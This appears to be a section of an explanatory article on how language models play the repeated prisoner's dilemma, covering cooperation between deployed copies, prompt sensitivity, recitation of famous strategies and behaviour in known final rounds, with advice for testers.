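*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that language models matched the best of 240 classical strategies in a tournament. This shows they can earn high payoffs against a varied field, but a high average over 240 opponents can hide a large shortfall against some of them.

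### Many deployed copies of one model

Self-cooperation matters much more for a widely deployed model than for a tournament entrant, because instances of the model may often deal with one another. But two instances are clones in Hutter's sense only if their prompts and settings also match. In practice, they work for different people and follow different instructions.

A small change in the instructions can end cooperation. Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o all switched to almost always defecting. Two instances of Claude with that sentence would each earn about 1 point a round. If only one had it, that instance would average about 3 points and the other 0.5. Developers should therefore test pairs of instances with different prompts as well as pairs with the same prompt.

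Updates and further training create more differences. Affonso found that GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and the later GPT-5 Mini only 6.3%. The results of Piche and colleagues suggest that copies of a model could learn to defect against each other if each company trained its own copy to maximise its own profit.

Wide deployment also makes inducing cooperation more important, because an opponent can practise against one instance for as long as it likes and then use what it learns against all the others.

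### Famous strategies and known final rounds

Language models learn from text that includes decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma. A model may therefore repeat a famous strategy instead of working out a good reply. Neutral names for the moves make the game harder to recognise, but a model may still recognise it from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Zúñiga Bolívar's third prompt style disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. For all four models, aggressive programs took over more often with this prompt than with the plain one when there was no noise and the programs started in equal numbers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, their share rose from 2% to 24%. The models may have been less likely to recall cooperative strategies from the literature, but the business setting could also have made the programs more competitive.

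Changing the game's rules is a better way to detect recitation. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the same strategy even when Pal and colleagues told it that each round had a 50% chance of being the last. An opponent who always defects against that strategy would average 7.3 points in total, compared with 6 for cooperating. Raising T to 7 would be another useful check, because two players would then do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily.

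The same model can also behave very differently in two studies. Llama 3.3 70B resembled generous tit-for-tat in Pal and colleagues' experiment, but in Affonso's it cooperated after only 14.3% of cooperative moves and 22.2% of defections. The studies used different prompts, temperatures and ranges of games, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

Affonso also told the models that the game would last ten rounds, so defection was the best move in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in that round 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from more than 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not reason backwards from the end.

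By Hutter's standards, cooperating in a known final round gives up 1 or 2 points, and defecting there doesn't count against self-cooperation, because that requirement concerns long-run play. When Pal and colleagues told the models that the game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated throughout. When they said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four still cooperated.

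Recent models may treat a known last round more like a separate game and defect in it. According to *CoopEval*, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, they consistently defect in single-round social dilemmas. Testers can avoid this problem by hiding the length of the game and leaving the last rounds out of the score.
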